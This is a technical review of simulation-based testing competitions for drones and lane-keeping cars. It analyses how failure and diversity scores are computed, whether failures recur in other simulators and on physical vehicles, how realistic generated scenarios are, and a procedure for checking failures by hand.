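PALM, a successor to TUMB, had by far the most confirmed failures but shared fourth place. On CS2, it submitted 58 tests, and only one of the 20 evaluated failed. On the other two missions, 39 of 40 failed, but its failure scores were low. Some of its tests used three boxes, which lowers the score.

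The number of boxes cannot fully explain PALM's score on CS5, where it had 19 confirmed failures. If these earned an average of one point each before adjusting for boxes and flight time, the total would be at least 2.5 points, even with three boxes per test and flights that lasted the full 500 seconds allowed, but PALM scored 0.80. The organisers may have kept the penalty for similar flights, or given no points for flights that ran out of time. Anyone reproducing the scores should therefore use the contest's scoring records as well as its formulas.

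### Diversity points for tests that do not fail

The 2025 diversity score included all evaluated tests, whether or not they failed. On mission CS4, OptObstacles had no confirmed failures in its seven tests but received the second-highest diversity score, 0.92. *OptObstacles at the SBFT 2025 Tool Competition* (2025) reports that the tool's preliminary tests produced more "soft failures" than full failures.

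The diversity ranking helped TGen-UQ more. It had only two confirmed failures across the three missions, but its layouts ranked first for diversity on two missions and second on the third. It finished third overall, ahead of PALM, which had 40 confirmed failures. TGen-UQ would have come fifth if only the failure ranks had counted.

A tool could earn a good diversity rank without trying to find failures. Two tests with boxes in opposite corners of the area have no overlap, so their diversity score is 1. In a contest with six tools, a tool that ranked first for diversity and last for failures would have an overall rank of 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 1 = 4.75 on a mission. A tool that ranked fifth for failures and last for diversity would do worse, with 5.25.

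A better rule would measure diversity only among confirmed failures. A suite with no failures would then score zero. A suite with one failure has no pairs to compare, so the evaluator would have to choose a value for it in advance. Counting the confirmed failures that remain after merging near-copies would avoid this problem. Khatiri, Zohdinasab and colleagues (2025) published the 2025 suites and the scoring details in *ICST 2025 UAV testing competition*, so researchers can try these rules on them.

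### Layouts and flights scored separately in 2026

The 2026 rules divide diversity into *input diversity*, for the layouts, and *output diversity*, for the flights:

overall rank = 0.50 × failure rank + 0.25 × input diversity rank + 0.25 × output diversity rank

Input diversity is calculated with formula D, which Shrinah and colleagues' tool also uses to choose its tests. This partly explains why the tool scored well on it. Output diversity is the average DTW distance between each test's flight path and the most similar other path in the suite.

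Suite size affects input and output diversity in opposite ways. A suite of twenty tests, each with two equal, non-overlapping boxes, has an input diversity of 40, while a suite of five such tests has 10. Output diversity usually falls as tests are added, as any nearest-neighbour distance does. Evaluators should therefore compare suites of the same size, or random samples of the same size drawn from them.

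Shrinah and colleagues scored the 2026 entrants on CS2, CS4 and CS5. They included their own tool in the ranking, so the overall ranks below are a recalculation without it:

| Tool | Total failure score | Sum of failure ranks | Sum of input diversity ranks | Sum of output diversity ranks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 47.68 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 4.25 |
| TLQD | 16.90 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 6.00 |
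| Surrealist (baseline) | 20.69 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 7.75 |

*UAV Testing Competition 2026* (2026) lists four missions, so the official ranking by Uysal, Javadi and colleagues may differ from a ranking based on these three. Intelligent-UAV-Gen had the highest failure score on each of the three, which is stronger evidence than a high overall rank.

Measuring the diversity of flights is better than measuring the diversity of layouts, because different layouts can lead to similar flights. But harmless flights still count towards diversity. TLQD had the highest output diversity on all three missions, although only 21 of its 60 evaluated tests were confirmed failures. The scores do not show whether those 21 flights were diverse or most of the variety came from the other 39.

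The organisers had also planned to add wind in 2026, according to MazraehKhatiri. The *UAV Testing Competition Dataset*, which is linked to the contest, records the wind speed, direction and gusts for each flight. The 2026 formulas have no term for wind, so a fair comparison would need the same wind conditions for every tool.

### Reported and confirmed failures

The number of tests that a tool hands in is a poor guide to how many would fail again. Shrinah and colleagues give the confirmed failures on CS2, CS4 and CS5 for most tools from 2024 and all the 2026 entrants:

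| Edition and tool | Tests handed in | Tests evaluated | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: WOGAN-UAV | 181 | 60 | 30 (50%) |
| 2024: TUMB | 318 | 60 | 25 (42%) |
| 2024: AmbieGen | 131 | 60 | 21 (35%) |
| 2024: TAIiST | 24 | 24 | 19 (79%) |
| 2024: DeepHyperion-UAV | 34 | 32 | 14 (44%) |
| 2024: CAMBA | 80 | 51 | 8 (16%) |
| 2026: Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 159 | 56 | 43 (77%) |
| 2026: TLQD | 300 | 60 | 21 (35%) |
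| 2026: Surrealist | 172 | 53 | 21 (40%) |

TAIiST, which uses a large language model to design layouts, had the highest share of confirmed failures in 2024 but came last. It submitted few tests, and some used up to four boxes, so its failures scored few points.

CAMBA, by contrast, had the second-highest score on CS5, 3.16, with only one confirmed failure in 11 tests. A single test with two boxes can score that much only if nearly every flight crashes and the average flight takes less than four minutes. Otherwise, some of the points must have come from tests that were dangerous in only some flights.

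The 2024 and 2026 results are not directly comparable because the organisers drew tests at random in 2024, while the tools chose their own 20 in 2026. Choosing well should raise the share of confirmed failures, but tests that looked most dangerous in one flight may have done so by chance. On CS5 in 2026, Surrealist submitted 79 tests, and none of the 20 evaluated was a confirmed failure.

TLQD submitted 100 tests on each mission, the same number as its simulation budget. It probably submitted every test it had simulated, including those that passed, so counting its 300 tests as reported failures would be misleading.

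The definition of a confirmed failure can also exclude dangerous tests, because it uses the average distance across flights. If the drone crashes once and passes at 2.4 metres in two other flights, the average distance is 1.6 metres, so the test does not count as a confirmed failure. It still earns an average of 1.67 points, more than a confirmed failure in which the drone always passes at 1.2 metres. An evaluator should also report how many of each test's flights came within 1.5 metres and how many ended in a crash.

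## Whether the failures are realistic and the diversity meaningful

A tool can find many confirmed and apparently varied failures that no developer needs to fix. Different roads may all make the car drive in much the same way. A failure may also come from the simulator rather than the driving software, or from a situation that will never occur on a real road.

### Do varied roads produce varied driving?

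Scoring a tool by the shapes of its roads makes sense only if differently shaped roads make the car drive differently. *Does Road Diversity Really Matter in Testing Automated Driving Systems?* examines this assumption on roads from AmbieGen, WOGAN, Frenetic and a random generator. Its 2022 plan describes each drive by the car's speed, acceleration, braking, steering and position in the lane. The mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of each give 20 numbers per drive, and the difference between two drives is the distance between their scaled numbers.

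The researchers planned to draw 100 random sets of roads at each of four sizes: 10, 20, 50 and 100 roads. For every set, they would calculate how varied the roads were and how varied the driving was, separately for BeamNG.AI and Dave-2. They planned to use 47 measures of road diversity. Nine distances between roads, each combined in five ways, gave 45 of them, and the other two used no distances.

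The completed study found the strong correlation reported earlier, up to 0.95 for a feature map. The correlation held for sets with roads of different lengths, so testers do not have to adjust for length.

The correlation of 0.95 may be too optimistic for comparing tools. A set of 100 roads usually fills more cells and contains more varied driving than a set of 10. If the correlation was calculated across sets of all sizes, some of it comes from size alone. The planned sets were also random samples from several generators, whereas a search that stays near its first failure produces much less varied sets.

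The direction of a road may matter for Dave-2 but not for BeamNG.AI. According to the plan, Dave-2 takes the position of the sun and the car's shadow into account, so the researchers decided to analyse its roads both with and without rotating them to a common direction. A rotated copy of a road could therefore expose a real weakness in Dave-2, although it adds nothing for BeamNG.AI.

Many individual roads may also add nothing, even when the correlation between sets is strong. *Coverage-Guided Road Selection and Prioritization for Efficient Testing in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) notes that many roads in large collections produce redundant driving behaviour.

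In traffic scenarios, variety in the description can disappear when the scenario runs. *Teach-to-Crash* compares its own tool with PAFOT and with ChatScene, which generates scenarios from descriptions in words. Novelty here is the average difference between a new scenario and the earlier ones in the same run:

| Tool | Novelty | Distinct failing scenarios per run |
|---|---|---|
| Teach-to-Crash | 0.54 | 405 |
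| ChatScene | 0.52 | 199 |
| PAFOT | 0.34 | 236 |

ChatScene's scenarios were almost as novel as Teach-to-Crash's but produced half as many distinct failures. According to the paper, this is because differently worded scenarios often lead to similar behaviour in the simulator. The table does not prove this, because the number of distinct failures also depends on how often each tool causes a collision. It does show that novelty is a poor guide to the variety of failures, since PAFOT had the least novel scenarios but more distinct failures than ChatScene.

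### The diversity measure in the 2025 selection contest

At the 2025 ICST contest, tools had to select tests likely to fail from 36 existing suites. Birchler and colleagues found "no clear indication" of a difference in diversity between the tools. The table shows averages over the suites, with the standard deviation between suites in the last column.

| Tool | Share of selected tests that failed | Diversity score | Standard deviation |
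|---|---|---|---|
| ITS4SDC | 80% | 0.036 | 0.010 |
| DRVN | 74% | 0.040 | 0.013 |
| Graph Selector | 54% | 0.035 | 0.009 |
| CertiFail | 52% | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| DETOUR | 47% | 0.038 | 0.012 |
| Random selection | 38% | 0.039 | 0.011 |

The diversity score is the average curvature of the selected roads, which does not measure how much the roads differ from one another. Fifty copies of a road with a curvature of 0.04 score 0.04, and so does a mixture of 25 straight roads and 25 roads with a curvature of 0.08. Similar scores therefore mean only that the tools selected roads with similar average curvature, and the selections may have differed greatly in variety.

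Even for average curvature, the conclusion is slightly too cautious. CertiFail's score is 0.009 below that of random selection. If the 36 suites are independent samples, this gap is almost four times its standard error, so CertiFail probably did choose gentler roads. ITS4SDC, the most accurate tool, chose roads that were no bendier than randomly selected ones, so it was not simply picking the roads with the most bends.

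### Do failures recur in another simulator?

A failure caused by the driving software should usually recur when the same scenario runs in a different simulator. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) tested this for PeVi, an industrial system that warns drivers about pedestrians, using two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. In every scenario, a car drove along a straight street while a pedestrian crossed from the right. The search could change the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting point, direction and speed.

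They ran the same genetic algorithm 40 times in each simulator, for 150 minutes per run, and kept ten scenarios from each run. A scenario was a safety violation if the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian and PeVi had failed to detect the danger. They then ran each simulator's 400 scenarios in the other.

| Simulator used for the search | Violations found | Violations that recurred in the other simulator | Scenarios with the same verdict in both |
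|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) | 211 (53%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) | 376 (94%) |

The two searches found almost the same number of violations, but two-thirds of those from PreScan did not occur in Pro-SiVIC. In 106 of these 151 cases, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other, which suggests that the simulators move them differently. In the other 45, the situation was still dangerous but PeVi detected the pedestrian. The simulated pedestrians also looked different, with a man swinging his arms in PreScan and a woman pumping hers like a sprinter in Pro-SiVIC.

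The search may partly explain the low agreement for PreScan. A search moves towards whatever lowers its fitness value, including quirks of its simulator, so it can concentrate on situations where another simulator would give a different result.

Developers would also have looked for different faults depending on the simulator. Most violations in PreScan involved a car travelling faster than 68 km/h. In Pro-SiVIC, the best predictors were the pedestrian's direction and speed. In both simulators, PeVi failed in every scenario with the car at 72 km/h or more. This was the only pattern they shared, so a developer should investigate it first.

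Borg and colleagues recommend testing in several simulators. In *Two is Better Than One* (2023), Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues developed this idea into the digital siblings mentioned earlier. They used two simulators with different physics engines, BeamNG and Udacity, to predict failures in a third, which models a 1:16-scale electric car called the Donkey Car. They tested three lane-keeping networks, including Dave-2, on 10,260 roads generated by DeepHyperion.

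The method sorts the roads into a feature map and calculates, for each simulator, the share of roads in each cell on which the car fails. It then multiplies the two shares. If the car fails on every road in a cell in both simulators, the result is 1. If it fails on half of them in one simulator and none in the other, the result is 0, so a cell scores above 0 only if the car fails there in both simulators.

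Each network was trained twice, once on simulated images and once on images that another network had altered to look like photographs. The table shows how well the failure shares correlate with those of the simulated Donkey Car.

| Network and training images | BeamNG | Udacity | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2, simulated | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Chauffeur, simulated | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
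| Epoch, simulated | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Dave-2, photo-like | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Chauffeur, photo-like | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Epoch, photo-like | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The combination had the highest correlation in four of the six cases, but its average correlation of 0.55 was only slightly above the 0.54 for BeamNG alone. Udacity alone averaged 0.47. Using a second simulator therefore mainly protects testers who do not know which simulator is better, because the extra simulations add little for those who already have the better one.

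The correlations for photo-like images are lower partly because the networks that used them drove better. They completed an average of 95% of a set of random roads with the simulated Donkey Car, compared with 69% for the networks trained on simulated images, so there were fewer failures to predict.

The road-generation contests also used BeamNG, so these results are relevant to the contest scores. A correlation of 0.54 accounts for about 29% of the variation between cells, so failures in BeamNG weakly predict where a different car will fail.

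### From the simulator to a physical vehicle

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, compared a physical Donkey Car with its simulated version on the same 11-metre track. They trained three driving networks, Dave-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, separately for each car and checked that every network could drive 50 laps without leaving the track. They then disturbed the camera images in 19 ways, such as blur, noise and fog, at five strengths. Across the three networks, this gave 285 one-lap tests for each car. The totals below add up the results for all three networks.

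| Result of the lap | Simulated car | Physical car |
|---|---|---|
| stayed on the track | 88 | 79 |
| left the track but recovered | 45 | 15 |
| left the track and did not recover | 152 | 191 |

The car had 197 failures in simulation and 206 on the physical track, but it recovered much less often on the track. A tester who relied on the simulator would have estimated the failure rate well but underestimated how serious the failures were.

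When Stocco and colleagues added patterns designed to mislead the networks, the simulator instead overstated failures. The simulated car failed in 32 of 36 laps and the physical car in 22. The Chauffeur network failed in eight of its 12 laps in simulation and none on the physical track. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the natural noise in real images makes such attacks less effective. Because the simulator can err in either direction, testers cannot correct for the reality gap by adding a fixed margin to the simulated results.

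In undisturbed driving, the two cars' steering commands were statistically indistinguishable, but their paths differed. The physical car made sharper and more frequent corrections, perhaps because its motors and wheels take time to respond. Checking a network's output on individual images would miss this difference.

Some of the differences may have other causes. Each car had its own training data. Each also drove only one lap per combination of network, disturbance and strength, so chance affects the individual results. Because the track never changed, the study does not show whether a physical car would fail on a road that a search finds in simulation. The digital-siblings experiment did use roads from a search, but its Donkey Car was simulated.

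For drones, Surrealist, described by Khatiri and colleagues, reduces the gap between simulation and reality by starting from a recorded real flight. It takes what it can from the flight log, which includes sensor readings, positions and commands, then searches for values of the missing properties that make the simulated drone fly as the real one did.

A close match shows that the simulator can reproduce the original flight. It is weaker evidence that the simulator is accurate for the layouts Surrealist creates by moving the obstacles, and it weakens further as the search moves away from the original. The evaluation used only simulated flights, so it does not show how many of the dangerous layouts would endanger a real drone. Aerialist can also run tests on real drones, so a tester could fly a few layouts outdoors with soft obstacles.

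### Could the scenario occur?

The contests' validity rules exclude undrivable roads but still allow roads that nobody would build. The sharpest bend in the encoding used for WOGAN has a radius of about 14 metres. A car taking it at 70 km/h would need a sideways acceleration of 2.7 g, far more than ordinary tyres can provide. A more normal 0.3 g at that speed would require a radius of about 130 metres. A person can see that such a sharp bend belongs in a car park or at a junction, but the contest software accepts it anywhere.

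The contest worlds also leave out most of what makes driving difficult. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* (2023) gives simplicity as the reason for the fixed weather and road layout. In the drone contests, the obstacles are boxes that never move. No search in these worlds can find a failure caused by rain, a hill, a parked car or a bird. Plans to add obstacles and weather to the car contest date from 2025, but Aryan and colleagues still list such additions as future work in 2026.

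Some researchers measure realism automatically. *LD-Scene* (2025), a generator of dangerous traffic scenarios, uses the rates at which vehicles leave the road or collide, and the acceleration of the surrounding traffic. These measures can detect physically absurd traffic, but a vehicle can drive smoothly and still do something no driver would. Lower acceleration counts as more realistic for the surrounding traffic, while higher acceleration counts as more adversarial for the attacking vehicle. A scenario can therefore score well on both even if the vehicle that causes the crash is the least realistic one in it.

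Crash records are a more direct source of realistic scenarios. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, started with 2,295 crashes of automated vehicles reported to NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. They removed reports with redacted descriptions, which left 1,911. They then kept only the 235 crashes in which both vehicles were going straight or turning, about a tenth of the original number, because these were easy to reproduce in their simulator.

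They sorted these crashes by the type of road, the movements of the two vehicles and whether there were roadworks. Only 14 of the 25 permitted combinations occurred. One of them, in which both vehicles go straight at an intersection without roadworks, accounted for 104 crashes. Such counts help in judging a tool's results, because a failure in a common situation usually deserves attention before one in a situation that has never occurred.

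Parashar and Fan grouped the crashes into 20 clusters and used a language model to turn each cluster into a scenario. The model first rewrote the crash description, then chose the positions, speeds and manoeuvres, and finally adjusted these numbers to bring the vehicles closer together. In 17 of the 20 scenarios, the road type, movements and roadworks all matched the cluster.

The scenarios are realistic in their general type, but not necessarily in the details that make them dangerous, so they should not be counted as reproductions of 17 real crashes. The model changed descriptions to fit the manoeuvres available in the simulator, such as accelerating and then braking suddenly. It also replaced crashes that the simulator could not recreate or that were irrelevant to the software under test. For one cluster without useful details, it invented a plausible crash. The final adjustment moved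 scenarios further from the records, reducing the smallest gap between the vehicles in 14 of 16 cases.

Even with better processing, crash records would still contain only what has already happened to vehicles on the roads where companies operate them. A new driving system may fail in situations that earlier systems handled well.

### Why unrealistic tests can still be useful

The crash-record experiment also shows that an unusual or even mistaken scenario can reveal a real weakness. Four of the 20 scenarios led to a collision before any adjustment, and all four contained roadworks. Only nine of the 235 crashes involved roadworks, and the model had added them to one of the four scenarios by mistake. The driving software often hit traffic cones, which it handled less well than larger obstacles. A developer should fix this even though one scenario did not match its record.

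The same argument applies to strange roads. If BeamNG.AI leaves the lane in a 14-metre bend, it may be planning its speed wrongly. The same mistake might cause a failure in a gentler bend on a wet road, which the contest cannot simulate. An extreme test makes the mistake easier to find, but the developer still has to show that the mistake matters under ordinary conditions.

A simple shared world also makes comparisons fairer. If one tool's roads were dry and another's icy, nobody could tell whether the tool or the ice had caused the extra failures. The road-diversity study similarly left out traffic so that only the roads could explain differences in the driving.

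This defence supports comparing tools within the contest world, but not assuming that the best tool there will also be best elsewhere. The results for BeamNG.AI and Dave-2 differed considerably even though only the driving agent, its speed and the tolerance changed. Adding weather and traffic could change the ranking at least as much.

### Checking a sample of failures by hand

Automatic scores cannot settle whether a failure is worth fixing, so an evaluator should look at some of the failures, as Humeniuk and colleagues did with Dynasto's crashes. The following procedure adds checks for realism and transfer:

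1. **Draw the sample.** Take 30 failures at random from each tool's confirmed failures, mix them and hide the tools' names. Choosing the most striking failures would make the results look better than they are.
2. **Watch each recording.** Mark failures that the simulator or the test software caused. In the contest data, the road-diversity researchers found a few drives in which the car set off in the wrong direction. Such a drive can count as a failure without revealing anything about lane keeping.
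3. **Judge whether the situation could occur.** Two people should answer separately for the roads or flight areas where the software will operate, and give a reason. A third person can settle disagreements. The evaluator should report how often the first two agreed.
4. **Make the scenario milder.** Reduce the sharpest curvature from 0.07 to 0.06, then 0.05, until the car passes, or widen the gap between two boxes in small steps. A failure that persists on an ordinary road matters even if the original road was absurd.
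5. **Try another simulator.** Repeat each test several times there, and use a physical vehicle where this is safe. Mark failures that do not recur, but keep them, because the second simulator may be the one that is wrong.
6. **Look for the cause.** Note which component probably failed and whether anyone still maintains it. This applies to the obstacle-avoidance module in the drone contests as much as to any other component. A failure in abandoned software can still help to compare tools, but nobody is likely to repair it.
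7. **Report the number left after each step.** If six of a tool's 30 failures come from the simulator, the best estimate is 20%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 39%. Even if none of the 30 do, the share among all of the tool's failures could still be almost 10%.
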